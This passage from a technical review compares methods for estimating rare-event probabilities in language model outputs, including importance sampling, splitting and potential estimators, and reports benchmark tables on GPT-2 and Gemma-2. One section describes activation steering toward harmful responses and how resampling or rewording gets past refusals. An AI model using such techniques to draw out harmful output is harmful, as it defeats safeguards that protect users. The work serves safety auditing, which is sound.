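where n is the number of responses used to compute the ESS. While the event occurs in less than 10% of the batch, the rule uses the whole batch and a target of 0.005. After that, it uses only the responses with the event and a target of 0.1. λ starts at 10 and cannot go below 0.1.

With these settings, the rule mostly relaxes a penalty that starts out strong. The ESS of 128 responses is at least 1, or 0.0078 of the batch. This is already above the first target, so λ can only fall in the first phase. In the second phase, λ can rise by at most 0.1% per step. Even when the ESS is on target, the proposal may not cover the event.

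### Results on 319 events

Yang and colleagues tested 319 combinations of event, model and response length. The models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. In 246 combinations, the event was the appearance of a particular token. Another 63 used a profanity classifier with different thresholds, and ten required three tokens together. The lowest event probabilities were about 10⁻⁹.

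To get reference values for the tokens, they drew about a million responses from the base model and, in each one, added up the probability of v at each position until v first appeared. The expected value of this sum is exactly μ. Even for the rarest 50-token event, with μ = 4 × 10⁻⁹, the relative standard error was 0.74%.

They measured error in orders of magnitude, as the absolute value of log₁₀(estimate/μ), and reported the error that 95% of repeated estimates stay within. An error of 1 means the estimate is ten times too high or too low, and an estimate of zero has infinite error. Mean squared relative error can mislead because an underestimate never contributes more than 1, while an estimate 100 times too high contributes 9,801. For one very rare token, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet that token showed the largest improvement over plain sampling when measured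 by squared error.

The table gives the number of samples needed for an estimate to be within a factor of ten of the true value 95% of the time, for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Each figure is a geometric mean over ten tokens.

| Model and length | Iterative Unalignment | Plain sampling | Speed-up, training included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million | 1,750 |
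| GPT-2, 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million | 1,660 |
| GPT-2, 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million | 949 |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 1,445 | 135 million | about 2,400 |

The last speed-up is calculated from the published running times. At 50 tokens, training and sampling took about 37 minutes on one A100 GPU, while plain sampling would take about 25 days.

Gemma-2 needed four times as many samples as GPT-2 at the same length, and its estimates from 128 samples were also less accurate. Yang and colleagues suggest that its vocabulary, which is five times as large, may partly explain this. The speed-up is still no lower for Gemma-2, because training takes up most of the computation and the Gemma-2 tokens were somewhat rarer.

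### When plain sampling is cheaper

Plain sampling needs about 3/μ responses to estimate μ to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. For common events, this is less work than training a proposal. The table shows seven of the ten events that required three tokens in a ten-token response from GPT-2. A speed-up below 1 means plain sampling took less work.

| Required tokens | Probability | Plain samples | Iterative Unalignment | Speed-up, training included |
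|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and (in order) | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| the, was, people (in order) | 0.00010 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| a, the, king (in order) | 0.000030 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| the, was, connect (in order) | 0.0000013 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |
| the, was, and (any order) | 0.0066 | 455 | 256 | 0.007 |
| the, was, village (any order) | 0.000081 | 37,162 | 640 | 0.56 |
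| the, was, connect (any order) | 0.0000037 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 |

Iterative Unalignment did worse than plain sampling on six of the ten events. Training took as much compute as drawing nearly 70,000 plain samples, so the method saves compute only when an event's probability is below about 4 in 100,000. Letting the parts of an event occur in any order makes the event more likely but harder to estimate with this method, because the proposal has to cover several orderings at once.

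The profanity events were also fairly common, with probabilities of at least 6 × 10⁻⁵. Iterative Unalignment needed fewer samples than plain sampling in 44 of 47 cases. For ten-token responses at the strictest threshold, it reduced the number of samples from 34,858 to 64 on GPT-2 and from 47,311 to 384 on Gemma-2. If training took as much compute as it did for single tokens, plain sampling would still have used slightly less compute overall in both cases.

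### Why the cross-entropy baselines failed

The cross-entropy method trains a proposal on its highest-scoring samples. Yang and colleagues tried several versions, using the same surrogate as the score. The standard version, which uses importance weights, barely made the events more common when it was used to train GPT-2's parameters. After 300 rounds, a token with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ appeared once in 64,000 responses. Without the importance weights, training concentrated the model on sequences it had already sampled, and the estimates were far too low.

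The best version searched for a vector to add to the model's hidden activations or output scores, without changing its weights. Each round, it drew 128 random vectors, generated one response with each, and moved towards the average of the top 30%. It needed fewer samples than plain sampling on some ten-token tests, but gave no measurable improvement at 50 tokens.

Gradient training on the same kinds of vector did better than the cross-entropy method at 50 tokens, and training the model's weights did better still. The gradient probably helps because it directly raises the probability of v at every position, even in responses where v was never sampled. The cross-entropy method can only favour vectors or responses that scored well. Yang and colleagues tried only some versions and settings, so the comparison doesn't rule out better ones.

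### Steering towards harmful responses

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* builds a proposal for harmful responses by adding a vector to the model's activations. The vector is the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe examples. Two settings keep the proposal close to the base model. One mixes the base model into each next-token distribution, and the other switches to the base model after a certain number of tokens. Every token ratio after the switch is 1, so the rest of the response can be long without making the weights more unequal.

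The method chooses the steering strength, mixing share and switching point together. It generates responses with random settings and selects the combination that gives the weighted harmful responses the highest log-probability. This is a cross-entropy objective with only three parameters to fit, but it needs some harmful responses to begin with.

Steering needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The tests used full responses to realistic harmful requests, on models of up to 8 billion parameters and the larger Phi-4. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable token, but it answered 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random attempts.

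Small changes in wording also had large effects. Paraphrasing one request raised the estimated probability from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28. The first figure is far too small for the plain-sampling check to confirm. The method also requires access to the model's activations, and any error by the judge model that labels responses as harmful carries over to the estimate.

### Markov chains and splitting

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample from reward-tilted distributions without a trained proposal. They use a Markov chain that repeatedly cuts a response at a random point and regenerates the rest, then combine samples from many tilt strengths to recover the probabilities under the base model. On an 8-million-parameter story model, this reached readability scores far rarer than plain sampling could with the same number of tokens. Doubling the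 chain length changed some tail estimates by nearly their own size, so those estimates are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

Yang and colleagues ran this method on five tokens, using their surrogate as the reward and 1.38 times the computation of one of their estimates. It did well on the most common token but found no occurrences of the three with probabilities below 2 × 10⁻⁶. But the tilts may have been too weak. They made the most common token only 1.7 times as frequent as under the base model, and their strengths were the same for every token. Dorman and colleagues note that properties that are almost always zero need a smooth proxy, so this method also depends on a good substitute signal.

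*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also samples only from the base model. At regular checkpoints, the method sorts partial responses into groups and gives each group about the same number of continuations, while keeping the group's total weight unchanged. Unlikely but promising beginnings therefore get more continuations. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping. The method worked best when it grouped responses by the model's internal activations early on and by the classifier's score later.

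The experiment estimated the probability of a toxic-story event, which was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, using 14,336 samples per estimate and 40 runs. The best version had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for steering and 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ for twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Plain sampling would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, so steering and twisted sequential Monte Carlo did worse than plain sampling by this measure. But plain sampling would return zero in 84% of runs, while these two methods returned zero in about one run in nine. They would probably do better than plain sampling if error were measured in orders of magnitude.

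Weighted ensembles are also useful when the definition of the event changes later. In one test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event about seven times as likely. Estimates from the reused ensemble samples were within 15% of the new probability, and within about 2% for the versions that used activations. Estimates from the two proposal-based methods were about 60% off, because their samples concentrated on the original event.

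Splitting methods express a small probability as a product of larger ones. If each of nine successive thresholds keeps 10% of the samples that passed the one before, a sample passes the last with probability 10⁻⁹. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses this approach and chooses the thresholds during the run. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use splitting to estimate how often random inputs make a given token the model's top choice. Importance sampling over inputs often found no such input and gave an estimate of zero. They instead search over the model's internal activations, which avoids many of these zeros but introduces bias if their fitted distribution of activations is wrong.

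Parulekar and Liu found that their method was usually better than an older one when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The older method, which tends to overestimate, was better when underestimates counted much more, as they might in a safety audit.

### Using the probabilities of unsampled tokens

For some events, one can estimate the probability much better than by counting occurrences, without changing the proposal. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh et al., 2026) starts from a potential, a function φ(s) that estimates the final result from a partial response s. Its estimator takes the potential of the empty response and adds the expected change in φ at each position, averaged over all possible next tokens. The estimator is unbiased for any potential that meets a mild condition on its variance. It has zero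 variance if φ(s) is exactly the probability that the event will occur after s, which is also the look-ahead quantity that the ideal proposal needs.

One study used 4,000 responses to estimate how often GPT-2 writes particular phrases. For half of the 3,700 phrases it could compare reliably, its method needed at most about 1.2% of the computation of plain sampling. Phrases of seven or more tokens never appeared in four million plain samples, but the method still produced an estimate for each.

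The gain was much smaller for properties of a whole text. When Re and colleagues added learned potentials to Dorman and colleagues' readability estimates, the variance fell by a median of 12%, the same reduction that about 900,000 extra responses would have given.

If φ(s) is 1 once token v has appeared and 0 before, the potential estimator is exactly the sum that Yang and colleagues used for their reference values. Based on the precision they report for the rarest 50-token event, this estimator would have a relative error of only about 23% with 1,103 ordinary responses and no training. The large speed-ups in the main results of Iterative Unalignment are therefore measured against counting occurrences, not against the best available method for single tokens. Yang and colleagues chose these events because they could verify the answers, and they point out that most events can't be checked this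 way.

### Events without an obvious surrogate

A failure such as an agent deleting important data is easy to detect afterwards, but progress towards it is hard to measure. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step as the surrogate, such as issuing a delete command. This surrogate would also favour harmless deletions, which waste samples but don't bias the estimate. A surrogate that is too narrow is worse, because the proposal may almost never produce some kinds of failure, and an estimate that misses them is too low.

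In a preliminary test, a proposal trained to produce the token "connect" was used for related events. The error grew when other tokens also counted as the event and when the event required further tokens. No surrogate for a realistic failure was tested.

A good surrogate is not sufficient either. Yang and colleagues used their surrogate to guide a version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo on ten-token sequences, and the method was on average slightly less efficient than plain sampling because repeated resampling left too few distinct beginnings.

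The tests also used sequences of at most 50 tokens for GPT-2 and ten for Gemma-2, and each event needed its own training run. Over the thousands of tokens an agent generates, small differences between the proposal and the base model could again make the weights extremely unequal. The estimates would also be hard to check, because there are no independent reference probabilities at 10⁻⁸ for failures that depend on a judge's verdict.
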